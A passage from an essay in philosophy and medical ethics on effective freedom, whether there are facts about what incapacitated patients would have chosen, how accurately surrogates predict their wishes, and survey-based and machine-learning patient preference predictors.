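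Rule 2 does respond to individuals, but an 80% success rate doesn't show how many. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients have written so clearly that the hospital would read them correctly whatever they preferred. Another 20 have written so vaguely that it would always assume they were willing, and the last 20 so vaguely that it would always assume they refused. If nine in ten patients in each group want the treatment, the hospital is right about all 60 in the first group, 18 in the second and 2 in the third, which makes 80. Yet it tracks the preferences of only the first 60. Alternatively, it might misread the same 20 patients whatever they preferred, perhaps because it misses their irony, and track the preferences of the other 80.

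A small change to Rule 1 would do more for individuals than Rule 3 does. The hospital still treats everyone by default, but patients can carry a card refusing the treatment, and half of the unwilling ones do. It then treats all 90 willing patients and 5 of the 10 unwilling ones, which gives 95 matches and a group responsiveness of 0.50. If the willing patients would have been just as likely to carry a card had they opposed the treatment, the hospital tracks about half of all the patients. Under Rule 3 it tracks none of them, even though group responsiveness is higher.

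| Rule | Matches | Group responsiveness | Patients who would get what they preferred, whichever way they leaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Treat everyone | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Read each patient's statements | 80 | 0.60 | 60 or 80 in the two cases above |
| 3. Treat the young only | 86 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Treat everyone without a refusal card | 95 | 0.50 | About 50 |

Pettit's condition depends on the last column, and filling it in requires knowing how the hospital makes its decisions, not just what each patient wanted and got. The same is true of a preference predictor, a statistical or AI model that estimates what a particular person would choose. A predictor that uses only facts such as age and sex works like Rule 3, however accurate it is, while one that uses the person's own statements may work more like Rule 2. An engineer could check by reversing what a person had said about the treatment, leaving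 her other details alone, and running the model again to see whether its prediction changes.

### How reliable the link must be

Pettit allows arrangements that make it only probable that a person will get what she prefers. He says that content independence comes in degrees, depending on how easily the person can get each option, and he thinks how much of it freedom requires is a matter of judgement or stipulation. It would be odd to require certainty, since people who decide for themselves also make mistakes. If a patient ticks the wrong box on a consent form and gets the opposite of what she wants, we would not conclude that she had no control over her treatment.

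The clear lower limit, however, is a coin toss. A hospital that decided this way would be right for half of the patients in each group, and their preferences would make no difference. At 80%, the patient's preference makes a large difference, but one patient in five still gets the opposite of what she wants. Whether that is good enough probably depends on the stakes and on whether anyone can correct the mistake afterwards. A friend who picks the right film four times out of five is doing well, but most people would be alarmed if a surgeon decided whether to operate with the same accuracy.

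An overall success rate can hide a failure in one direction. Under Rule 1 the hospital is right about 90% of its patients, including every willing patient but none of the unwilling ones. A willing patient who hears that the rule is 90% accurate may think it a fairly reliable guide to her wishes, though it would have failed her had she wanted to refuse. For content independence, the important figure is the success rate for the preference that the hospital satisfies less often, which is 80% under Rule 2 and zero under Rule 1. Even a high rate here is not enough, because Rule 3 gets 80% of the unwilling patients right and still tracks none of them.

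It also matters how the errors are spread across patients. In the version of Rule 2 with the clear and the vague patients, the preferences of 60 patients are fully decisive and those of the other 40 have no effect. If the errors were random instead, each patient would have an 80% chance of treatment if she wanted it and a 20% chance if she did not, so all 100 preferences would be partly decisive. Both versions give 80 matches and a group responsiveness of 0.60. The random version is fairer, but the other may be easier to improve, because the hospital could look for the patients whose statements are vague and ask their families about them.

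### Freedom without preferences

Pettit's account uses preferences to define freedom, and some philosophers think this is a mistake. Carter and Kramer (2008), in *How Changes in One's Preferences Can Affect One's Freedom*, defend what they call the pure negative conception. On this view, a person is unfree to do something if and only if other people's conduct or dispositions prevent her from doing it. Neither her preferences nor the value of what she is unable to do makes a difference. Berlin's prisoner poses no problem for this view, because the guards prevent him from leaving whether or not he wants to leave.

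On this view, a change of preference can still affect a person's freedom by changing how other people behave. If the prisoner's growing wish to leave led the guards to shut him out of the exercise yard, the guards' action, rather than the wish itself, would make him less free.

Carter and Kramer were replying to the political theorists Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees, who had approached negative freedom through counterfactual success, meaning whether a person would succeed in doing something if she tried. In *Counterfactual success again*, Dowding and van Hees (2008) explain that they want a conception of freedom that will eventually allow comparisons between groups within a society and between societies. They draw on Carter's and Kramer's earlier work but depart from it in several respects. The exchange concerns how far a definition of freedom can leave out a person's preferences.

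Counterfactual success does not apply unchanged to Sen's cases, because the unconscious patient cannot try to do anything. Pettit's account in effect replaces trying with preferring. The patient has a decisive preference when he would get the treatment if he preferred to have it and would avoid it if he preferred not to. This definition mentions preferences, but the patient's freedom does not depend on which preference he actually has. Someone could therefore accept Berlin's argument and still define freedom in terms of preferences, as long as the definition covers every preference the person might have had.

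The pure negative conception explains some of Sen's examples well without referring to preferences. Police who stop muggers remove an interference, and a government that eradicates malaria makes people unfree to catch it at home. The conception explains much less about the hospital example. Illness, rather than another person's conduct, stops the patient from accepting or refusing treatment, and he can do no more for himself if the doctors follow his preference than if they ignore it. If Sen is right that the doctors serve his liberty by following his preference, a definition of freedom that leaves out preferences is incomplete.

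Either kind of definition is hard to apply to the comparisons that Dowding and van Hees have in mind. Statistics can show that people in one country get the medical care they want more often than people in another, and could even show that willing patients get treatment much more often than unwilling ones. But hospitals that decide by age could produce the same figures as hospitals that listen to each patient, so anyone comparing the patients' freedom would also have to find out what the hospitals do when a patient wants something different from others her age.

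## Whether there is a fact about what someone would have chosen

In the example of the hundred patients, each patient either wanted the treatment or did not, and the hospital only had to find out which. Sen's account needs a similar fact whenever one person decides for another. Doctors can decide as an unconscious man would have chosen only if there is something he would have chosen. Often there is. A woman who has always refused blood transfusions on religious grounds would almost certainly have refused the one her doctors are now considering. But in other cases "she would have chosen A" is neither clearly true nor clearly false, and then the doctors have no choice to follow, however much they know about the patient.

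### The nearest possible worlds

Philosophers call a sentence such as "if I had struck this match, it would have lit" a counterfactual. The most popular account of when these sentences are true was developed by Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis in the late 1960s and early 1970s. It uses possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things could have gone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) explains, we look at the worlds in which I strike the match and which otherwise differ as little as possible from the actual one. In those worlds the match is dry and the room has oxygen, as in the actual world. If the match lights in all of them, the counterfactual is true. Worlds in which I strike it under water differ too much from the actual one to count.

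"If it had been up to her, she would have chosen A" is true if she chooses A in all the nearest worlds where the choice is hers. Suppose the woman on Sen's street could have decided whether there would be muggers on her way home. In the nearest worlds where she has this power, she cares as much about her purse and her safety as she actually does, so she chooses to have no muggers. There are also worlds where she chooses muggers because she has bet a friend that somebody will rob her, but they are further away.

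Which worlds are nearest depends on which similarities count. Kit Fine showed in 1975 that general resemblance is the wrong measure. If Richard Nixon had pressed the button to launch nuclear missiles, there would have been a war. But a world in which he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles is much more like ours than a world in ruins is. Lewis answered that avoiding large breaches of the laws of nature matters most, then matching as much of actual history as possible, and only then avoiding small breaches. Applied to a person's choice, this means keeping her life as it was until shortly before the decision, changing just enough for her to make it herself, and letting her character determine what she chooses. Whether the choice would have turned out well for her does not affect which world is nearest.

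Whether a claim about what someone would have chosen is true can also depend on context. In an example of W. V. Quine's, one speaker claims that if Caesar had been in charge in the Korean War he would have used the atom bomb, and another claims that he would have used catapults. The first speaker holds Caesar's ruthlessness fixed and the second holds his weapons fixed, and each can be right in a suitable conversation. *Was Quine right about subjunctive conditionals?* points out that Lewis and Stalnaker both accept that counterfactuals depend on context and are often indeterminate.

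### When the nearest worlds disagree

Suppose a patient has never made up her mind about a risky operation. In one of the nearest possible worlds where her doctors can ask her, she accepts it, and in another, equally near, she refuses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* illustrates this kind of tie with the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian, or Verdi French? Lewis held that a counterfactual is true only if it holds in all the tied worlds, so on his view both answers are false. The claims that the patient would have accepted the operation and that she would have refused it are false for the same reason. Stalnaker held that there is always a single nearest world, but that it can be vague which world that is. On his view it is true that she would have either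 accepted or refused, but neither answer is definitely true.

This could matter to a hospital with a written policy. On Lewis's account, a rule to operate only if the patient would have accepted forbids the operation, because it is false that she would have accepted. A rule to operate unless she would have refused requires it, because it is also false that she would have refused. The two rules sound alike and give the same result for every patient who would have made a definite choice. For other patients, whoever drafted the rule has in effect made the decision. On Stalnaker's account, neither rule gives a definite answer in these cases.

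Ordinary speech makes these gaps hard to notice. Todd, Rabern and Schwarz point out in *Illusions of Commutativity* that "Sam doesn't want to leave" usually conveys that Sam wants to stay, although Sam may not care either way. A daughter who tells doctors her father "wouldn't have wanted" a feeding tube may likewise mean that he would have refused one, or only that he would never have asked for one.

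Todd and colleagues think that "would" misleads people in the same way. Their example is a hundred identical fair coins that nobody flips. If there is always a fact about what would have happened, then perhaps the first coin would have landed tails and the second heads, although nothing about the coins or the rest of the world explains the difference. They find such facts hard to believe in. People who are evenly torn between two treatments seem to be in the same position as the coins.

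Coins also provide an argument for Stalnaker. Most people think it is 50% likely that an unflipped coin would have landed heads, and 50% likely that it would have landed tails. Since these cannot both be true, the two probabilities add up to 100%, which leaves no chance that both are false, as Lewis claims they are. Shaffer (2016), in *What if Bizet and Verdi Had Been Compatriots?*, argues that evenly matched cases have a purely epistemic explanation, so there is no need to suppose that the meaning of counterfactuals is vague. This dispute probably makes little difference to deciders such as doctors, because they cannot follow an answer that nobody could discover, even if it exists.

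The philosopher Alan Hájek draws a more radical conclusion from chance, that most ordinary counterfactuals are false. If there was any chance that the patient would have refused, then she might have refused, and it seems inconsistent to add that she would have accepted. Physics leaves a tiny chance of almost anything, so the same problem arises for most such claims. But Sen's account does not need such certainty. Hannes Leitgeb, for example, counts a counterfactual as true if the outcome would have been likely enough. Even on Hájek's view, it can be true that if the doctors had asked her, there would have been a 95% chance of her accepting. Since Pettit allows a preference to be only probably decisive, the doctors can follow her probable choice, unless her chance of accepting was close to one half.

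### Which patient to imagine

A person can also have firm views and still give different answers in different situations. Broström, Johansson and Nielsen raise this problem in *What the Patient Would Have Decided* (2007) for substituted judgment, the rule that a decision for an incapacitated patient should be the one the patient would have made if competent. The rule does not specify how competent. Broström points out in *The Substituted Judgment Standard* (2007) that it also leaves open the patient's mood, beliefs and circumstances at the time of the decision. If a man is unconscious after a car crash, should his doctors imagine him awake and in pain, awake with good painkillers, or as he was on the morning before the crash? He might agree to months of surgery in one of these situations and refuse it in another. Lewis's ranking does not clearly settle which situation to imagine, because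 waking the man now may take a medical miracle, while preventing the crash would change more of his history.

*A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* reviews the options that Broström, Johansson and Nielsen consider. One is to imagine the patient when he was last competent, but many people lose their abilities slowly, so their last competent decisions may be among their worst. Another is to imagine him when he was most capable, although he may have been living a very different life then. A third is to ask what he would characteristically have decided, but a man who was mildly depressed for most of his life might characteristically have been unable to decide. Doctors could instead combine the best features of different periods, or imagine him in ideal conditions, but then they would be following the choices of someone who never existed.

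The paper's example is Phil, a retired philosopher who spent his life on rational inquiry and his family. In old age he became anxious and panicked over small decisions. After a stroke he is permanently unconscious and on a respirator. The younger Phil would probably have wanted his doctors to turn it off, while the older Phil would probably have been too frightened to agree. The paper proposes that his daughter should ask what she would decide if she had his values. She would then use her own judgement and wouldn't have to reconstruct how Phil made decisions. But a bold daughter and a cautious one could start from the same values and reach opposite conclusions, so the decision would depend partly on the daughter's temperament. The proposal may be a good way to respect what Phil cared about, but it gives up on deciding as he would have.

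### How imagining a choice can change the chooser

In 1979 Brother Joseph Fox, a member of a religious order, suffered massive brain damage during a hernia operation. He had told his community that removing a respirator was right only when a patient was deeply unconscious and beyond hope. A New York court allowed his friend Father Eichner to have his respirator removed, because it judged that Fox would have chosen this if he had become competent for a moment. *Proxy Consent and Counterfactuals* (Nagasawa 2008) describes an objection that Edward Wierenga raised in 1983. If Fox had been able to choose, he would have been conscious, so he would not have met his own condition for removing the respirator.

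This is an example of the conditional fallacy, which the philosopher Robert Shope named in 1978. Hyun's *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy* quotes Robert Johnson's explanation that we commit the fallacy when we overlook how the thing we want to analyse depends on the conditional we use to analyse it. Here the doctors want to know Fox's preference about his unconscious self, but supposing that he can state it means supposing that he is conscious. Similarly, a man might love a surprise party, but if his wife let him decide whether to have one, it would no longer be a surprise.

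The judge in the earlier Karen Quinlan case had tried to avoid the difficulty by imagining her "miraculously lucid for an interval" and aware that she would soon relapse. Wierenga thought this failed too. If Fox had woken by a miracle, he might have begged his doctors to leave the respirator on in case another miracle happened, and nothing he had said earlier covered that situation.

Causal models, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others, replace nearness with an explicit list of what depends on what. To test a counterfactual, one sets a variable, cuts its links to its causes, and recalculates everything that depends on it. In Fox's case this would mean making him conscious while leaving the brain damage as it was. But his hopes depend on whether he is conscious, so the recalculation would change them too.

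Nagasawa gives a better solution, similar to one that Deborah Barnbaum proposed in 1999. We imagine Fox awake and ask what he would choose for himself as he actually is, unconscious and with no hope of recovery. The Fox who answers is in one possible world and the Fox on the respirator is in another, so nobody has to be conscious and unconscious at once. People make this kind of choice when they write instructions for a future illness. Johansson and Broström (2011), in *Counterfactual reasoning in surrogate decision making*, agree that this approach may avoid Wierenga's problem, but they are not satisfied with how its defenders have developed it.

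The solution does not help with people who have never been able to choose. John Storar was 52 and had a mental age of about 18 months. He had terminal bladder cancer, and his mother asked a court to stop his blood transfusions. The trial judge decided that Storar would have preferred to stop them if he had been able to decide. New York's highest court later compared the question to asking "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?" Nagasawa argues that nobody can identify the nearest world in which Storar is competent, or say what kind of man he is there. Even if the average person would have stopped the transfusions, there is no reason to think that a competent Storar would have been average.

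Nagasawa's argument also covers babies and small children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* likewise notes that substituted judgment does not seem to apply to people who have never been competent. Someone deciding for such a person can still do what is best for them and consider whether they dislike needles or enjoy company. But it is hard to see how this could give the person effective freedom in Sen's sense.

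### Choices that create a preference

Some competent adults also have no preference to follow. Suppose a woman with throat cancer can have surgery, which would destroy her voice, or radiotherapy, which would save it but give her less time to live. She thinks neither is better, but she does not think they are equally good. If she did, one extra month of life after surgery would make her prefer surgery, and it does not. Economists would call her preferences incomplete. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", which is different from one being better or both being equally good. In her view, a person facing such options can commit herself to one, which gives her a new reason to choose it.

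If the woman becomes unconscious before choosing, her doctors cannot discover her commitment by studying her, because she has not made one. They might still be able to predict what she would have said. Perhaps she would have agreed to whichever treatment the surgeon mentioned first. There would then be a fact about what she would have chosen, but it would reflect the order in which the surgeon mentioned the treatments rather than anything she cared about.

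The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a related problem among people who chose without difficulty. In experiments published in 1971, they offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the first kind but put a higher price on the second. Of the 173 people in the first experiment, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the likelier prize. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for one.

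Wording has similar effects on medical choices. When Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people in 1982 to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer, fewer chose surgery when given the chance of dying than when given the equivalent chance of surviving. For some people, then, the answer to "what would she have chosen if the doctors had asked her?" depends on how the doctors would have asked. Even a full description of the patient would not settle the answer, so we would also have to specify the wording, and a doctor who chooses the wording may influence which treatment she would have chosen.

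Not every preference is an artefact of how people are asked. No rewording would have persuaded the woman with religious objections to accept blood. People are most likely to construct a preference when the options are unfamiliar or when they must trade off things they rarely compare, and serious medical decisions often involve both.

### Choices that change the person

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices such as whether to have a child. A childless woman cannot fully know what being a parent would be like for her, and becoming one may change what she cares about most. She might choose to remain childless even though, if she had become a mother, she would have been glad she did.

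Even when there is a definite fact about what someone would have chosen, it may be less clear why a decider should follow it. Suppose a surgeon can save an unconscious athlete's life with an operation that will leave him paralysed. He would have refused it, because he cannot imagine such a life being worth living. If she operates, he may come to value his new life and be grateful to her. Respecting his effective freedom still means following the choice he would have made before the operation, since getting what one would choose is not the same as being pleased with what one gets. This seems right as an account of freedom, because if later gratitude were enough, a decider could justify overriding someone's choice by changing him until he approved. But the athlete's refusal would have been partly a guess about a life he had never experienced, so the surgeon has some reason to give it less weight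 than a refusal based on experience.

### The actual self and the informed self

One response to these difficulties is to follow what the person would choose if she understood everything relevant. Philosophers first developed this standard as an account of what is good for a person. Norlin (1995), reviewing Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, summarises that account as the view that a person's good is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood her situation and the ways her life could go, in imagination as well as intellect.

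A simple version of this standard commits the conditional fallacy. A patient who knows little about her illness has good reason to read a leaflet about it, but a fully informed version of her would not want to read it. Peter Railton avoided this in 1986 by treating the informed self as an adviser. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes the passage in which he asks what the informed self would want the actual self to want, or to seek, in the actual self's circumstances. The informed patient would want her uninformed self to read the leaflet. Railton's approach is very close to having the conscious Fox choose for the unconscious one.

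Rosati objected that a person's good has to connect with what she cares about. Full information might change her so much that the adviser cares about different things, and then it is unclear why the adviser's views should have any authority over her. Rosati also thought the full information account ties a person too closely to her current motives, since she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu (1997) replied that ideals can be part of a person's motivation, so the account can deal with questions about what kind of person to be. This seems a fair answer on ideals, but it does not show that they would survive full information.

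David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could acquire the necessary information. To compare two lives fully, the adviser would have to know from the inside what each is like. But part of what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community is not knowing the alternatives, which the adviser does know. If the adviser instead lived through each life in turn and forgot it before starting the next, it is doubtful that the memories could be combined into one point of view. Sobel also worried that a fully informed self might see the ordinary person's life as we might see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that it was not worth continuing. Doctors who followed such an adviser might turn off the respirators of patients who would have wanted to live.

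These objections are strongest against very thorough idealisation. If a man refuses an operation because he believes it kills half of all patients, when it kills one in a hundred, his doctors can reasonably ask what he would have chosen if he had known the true figure. They have corrected one belief and left his values alone. Broström and Johansson favour something like this, asking what the patient would have decided if he had known the relevant facts, thought the matter through and been free of undue influence from others. But a patient who thinks longer may also change his values, and there is no clear point at which the doctors stop correcting his choice and start replacing it. A defender of Sen's claim should probably correct as little as possible, because effective freedom is supposed to belong to the actual patient.

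The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky went much further in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. In one of his examples, a person choosing between two boxes picks box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky holds that in one sense the person wants box B. This is easy to accept, but Rosati's and Sobel's objections apply once the AI also has to work out what someone would want after becoming a different sort of person. Yudkowsky expected some of these extrapolations to be unpredictable or inconsistent, and he wanted the AI to act only where people's extrapolated wishes were clear and largely agreed. This is a sensible way to handle indeterminacy, but people might still not recognise the remaining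 wishes as their own.

### What a decider can still follow

Pettit treats a counterfactual choice as the expression of a disposition the person has now. This deals well with the conditional fallacy, because a disposition can exist even if testing it would interfere with it. A glass is fragile even if someone is ready to catch it if it falls. In the same way, Fox could have a settled preference about being kept alive while unconscious and beyond hope, even though waking him to ask would have changed the situation. The doctors can look for that preference.

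Pettit's reading also rules out some ways of filling in the imagined situation. If the disposition has to be a present one, then Phil at the height of his powers and an idealised Phil matter only as evidence. But some cases remain unsettled. The man in the car crash may be disposed to accept surgery when free of pain and to refuse it when in pain, and both dispositions are his. A person whose answers vary with the wording has one disposition for each wording. The woman with throat cancer has no disposition that favours either treatment, apart from accidents such as agreeing to whatever the surgeon mentions first. Permanently unconscious patients raise a further difficulty. A sleeping man keeps his preferences, but it is doubtful that Fox kept his after massive brain damage. His doctors may have had to rely on his last preference, which is reasonable to respect but is not a present disposition.

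A decider can also accept that there is more than one right answer. The doctors would consider several reasonable ways of imagining the patient and putting the question to him, and rule out whatever he would reject in all of them. Suppose the man in the crash would choose either surgery or physiotherapy, depending on his pain and on how the doctors described the risks, but would never choose to go without treatment. Leaving him untreated would clearly go against what he would have chosen. If the doctors operated, they would be doing something he might have chosen, but they could not claim that he would have chosen it over physiotherapy. Broström reaches a similar view by starting from the purpose of substituted judgment. If it is meant to show respect for the patient, then some ways of imagining him are disrespectful and therefore unacceptable, but the doctors do not need one exact description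 of him.

Allowing a range of answers deals with underspecified situations, and with incomplete and constructed preferences, by claiming less about what the person would have chosen. The patient has some effective freedom, since his preferences exclude certain outcomes, but somebody else decides within the range and may be able to pick whichever option is cheaper or easier. A range is of little use for Storar, because there is no basis for saying which answers belong in it. It doesn't help the surgeon with the athlete either, since the athlete's refusal was definite and the question was how much weight to give it.

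If the person can answer, it is usually better to ask her. She is already in the situation, so there is no need to imagine it. Asking also avoids the conditional fallacy, except in cases like the surprise party, where being asked spoils what the person wants. If her preferences are incomplete, she can settle the matter by committing to an option, which nobody else can do for her. She may still construct her answer on the spot, but a careful doctor can describe the risks in more than one way and see whether her answer stays the same. Asking doesn't remove the uncertainty in a transformative choice, but it lets the person who will live with the result decide whether to take the risk.

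Asking a person also tends to replace effective freedom with control, because if her answer settles the matter, she has made the decision herself. She might instead tell the decider what she cares about and leave the choice to them, like the traveller who left her brother to manage her money. A patient who is already unconscious can do neither.

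## Deciding for unconscious patients

Doctors cannot leave an unconscious patient's treatment undecided, and in many countries they work under the rule of substituted judgment, which is very close to Sen's standard. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides the rule into a counterfactual question (what would the patient have decided in these circumstances, if able?) and a moral claim that the right decision is the one the patient would have made. Researchers have spent decades measuring how often people answer the counterfactual question correctly, but hardly anyone has done this for Sen's other examples.

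Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) begin *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* with a typical case. S, a 26-year-old woman, collapses at home when her heart stops. An ambulance crew revives her, but the lack of oxygen has severely injured her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on a feeding tube. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

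### Directive, substituted judgment, best interests

Doctors usually look first for an advance directive, a document in which the patient said, while competent, which treatments she would accept. If there is none or it doesn't cover the situation, a surrogate, normally a close relative or someone the patient chose, makes a substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have. If nobody can tell what she would have decided, the doctors and the surrogate use the best-interests standard, which *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes as choosing whatever most promotes her overall well-being.

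In Sen's terms, following a directive respects the control that the patient exercised earlier. Substituted judgment aims at effective freedom, and the best-interests standard aims at well-being, though the patient's likes and dislikes count towards that too. So the usual order puts the patient's own decision above an estimate of what she would have decided, and that estimate above other people's view of what is good for her.

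Most people never write a directive, and those who do often fail to foresee the choice their doctors face. Considering the patient's best interests often does not settle the matter either. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out that if one treatment were clearly best, doctors could simply give it, but in many cases the best choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits. The decision whether to keep feeding S is one of these cases, so a lot depends on how well her family can work out what she would have said.

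### How well relatives predict

An unconscious patient can't confirm whether a substituted judgment matches what they want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that researchers instead give competent people hypothetical scenarios, such as a stroke that leaves them in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine, and ask which treatments they would want. They separately ask each person's surrogate to predict the answers.

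Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed 16 studies of this kind, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers. More than nine in ten scenarios were about treatment needed to keep the patient alive. Surrogates were right 68% of the time (95% confidence interval 63% to 72%). *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that their accuracy was 79% when the scenario concerned the patient's current health but only 58% when it concerned dementia, and that a single informal conversation about the patient's wishes did not improve it. Surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than next of kin assigned by law.

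Later work has found similar accuracy. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median accuracy of 71% across studies that included dementia or other cognitive impairment, with half of the results between 64% and 75%. The lowest and highest results, 33% and 100%, both came from one study of only 14 pairs. In that study, every surrogate who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, but only a third of those who heard a description did. If larger studies found the same, it would suggest that some surrogates know the patient well enough but fail because they cannot picture the illness.

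The evidence is mixed on whether surrogates predict a patient's wishes better after discussing them with the patient. In one study of 300 patient-surrogate pairs in Clayton and colleagues' review, surrogates had nearly twice the odds of being right if the patient had discussed end-of-life care with them in detail. In another, with 2,750 pairs, discussion made surrogates less likely to say they were unsure but no less likely to be wrong.

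Surrogates also tend to overrate their knowledge. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared what 667 Swiss people aged 50 and over believed about their partners with what the partners had said. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes about medical treatment rather well or very well. But 27.3% were wrong about whether the partner would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart or breathing stopped, not counting those who said they had no idea. People who felt sure were more accurate than people who did not, but on average they answered only about half a question more correctly out of three.

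These percentages can make surrogates look better at predicting patients' wishes than they are, for the same reason that treating everyone looked good in the example of the hundred patients. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* gives the full counts for 200 pairs of patients and surrogates. In the first scenario, 195 patients wanted a clot-dissolving drug rather than no treatment, and surrogates predicted correctly for 192 of the 200. But they recognised only one of the five patients who would have refused the drug. In the second scenario, 19 patients wanted a procedure to remove the clot instead of the drug, and surrogates recognised two of them. Always giving the majority's answer would have been right for 195 patients in the first scenario and 181 in the second, compared with 192 and 174 for the surrogates.

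Group responsiveness is zero when patients' preferences make no difference. It was about 0.18 in the first scenario and 0.06 in the second. The Swiss partners also did badly by this comparison. Of Meier and colleagues' respondents, 94.6% said they would forgo life-prolonging treatment if they had little hope of recovering capacity, but only 81.3% correctly predicted their partner's answer.

Earp and colleagues describe surrogates as only slightly better than chance. This seems too harsh if chance means a coin toss, since surrogates' 68% accuracy is well above 50%. But surrogates are supposed to know the patient, so they should also do better than a stranger who knows only what most people want, and it is unclear whether they generally do.

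One reason surrogates make mistakes is that they project their own wishes onto the patient. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports an experiment by Lauren Hersch Nicholas and colleagues, who gave nearly 6,000 people stories about an unconscious 85-year-old. Respondents who would want life-sustaining treatment for themselves were more likely to think that the surrogate should choose it. Support for treatment was also much lower for a patient with dementia (21.5%) than for one without (39.8%), and a gap of 18.6 percentage points remained even when the patient had a directive requesting treatment. The respondents were not relatives making a real decision, and the stories did not give the patient's chances of survival. But the result matters for Sen's claim, because a husband who assumes that his wife wants what he wants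 follows his own preference. If they happen to agree, she gets what she would have chosen, but her wishes had no influence on the decision.

### Patients who change their minds

Even a surrogate who knew exactly what a patient said last year might be wrong about what she would say now. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that asked a total of 5,711 patients about their preferences at least twice. In 10 of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. But an earlier review by Auriemma and colleagues found that most patients' preferences were stable and about 30% changed, according to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*.

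The reviews may disagree partly because of how they count. Murali and colleagues called a patient unstable if her answer changed at least once, and among the better studies, each extra round of questions was associated with an increase of about seven percentage points in the share of unstable patients. Some of this increase would happen even if nobody changed her mind. Suppose each patient has a settled view but gives the opposite answer 10% of the time, perhaps because she is tired or misreads the question. The chance that all her answers agree is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 with two rounds and 0.9⁷ + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.48 with seven. So 18% of patients would look unstable after two rounds and 52% after seven.

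However, some of the change isn't noise, since patients' preferences shifted with their health, their mood and their understanding of their prognosis. Some preferences also change more than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks and found that at least 80% gave a stable answer on the importance of being comfortable, staying independent and three other goals, but only 61% did on extending life. This is a problem for surrogates, because they usually have to decide whether to extend life.

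Changes in patients' preferences limit the accuracy of predictions based on what they said before. If 30% of patients have changed their minds since they last spoke about a yes-or-no choice, someone with a perfect record of what they said will be right about 70% of them. A surrogate who is right about 68% of the old answers will be right about the new ones in 0.68 × 0.70 + 0.32 × 0.30 ≈ 57% of cases, if the surrogate's errors are unrelated to these changes. That total includes the 9.6% of cases in which the surrogate is wrong about the old answer but matches the new one because the patient has changed their mind. A wife who sees her husband every day may notice that he has changed, so a good surrogate can do better than this.

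Some changes come from better information. In *A Randomized Trial of Shared Decision-Making*, doctors discussed the expected outcomes of resuscitation with some hospital patients. Among patients who had the usual conversation instead, 37.2% chose not to be resuscitated. Those who discussed the outcomes were 1.37 times as likely to choose this, and were less uncertain about their decision. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that older Swiss people who overestimated how many patients survive CPR were more likely to want it. Someone who predicts a patient's answer perfectly may therefore be predicting a choice based on a mistaken belief, but the studies of surrogates count the patient's answer as correct even when it is uninformed.

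### Predicting from surveys

Since strangers' answers compare well with relatives' judgments as a guide to what a patient would want, some ethicists have proposed using them. Annette Rid and David Wendler made the first detailed proposal for a patient preference predictor in 2014, developing an idea that dates from 2007. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) describes how it would work. Researchers would ask a large sample of the population about their age, gender, ethnicity, marital status, education, occupation, religion, place of residence, health, values and relevant experiences, and about what they would want in various medical scenarios. A statistical model would relate these characteristics to treatment preferences and use an incapacitated patient's characteristics to estimate the probability that she would want a particular treatment.

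For S, such a model might show that most young women of her background would not want tube feeding in her condition. Rid and Wendler wanted the model to help surrogates, who could combine its results with what they knew about the patient. They did not mean it to settle every case.

Starke and colleagues (2025) built and tested the first machine-learning version of the idea in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*. They used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in the same survey from which Meier and colleagues took their couples. They trained one model on demographic facts, a second on information a hospital would probably have on record, and a third on more detailed information about individual preferences. They split the participants into five groups and predicted each group's answers using models trained on the other four. The highest accuracy was 70.6%, for predicting whether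 a person would want CPR. All three models predicted participants' answers more accurately than their partners did.

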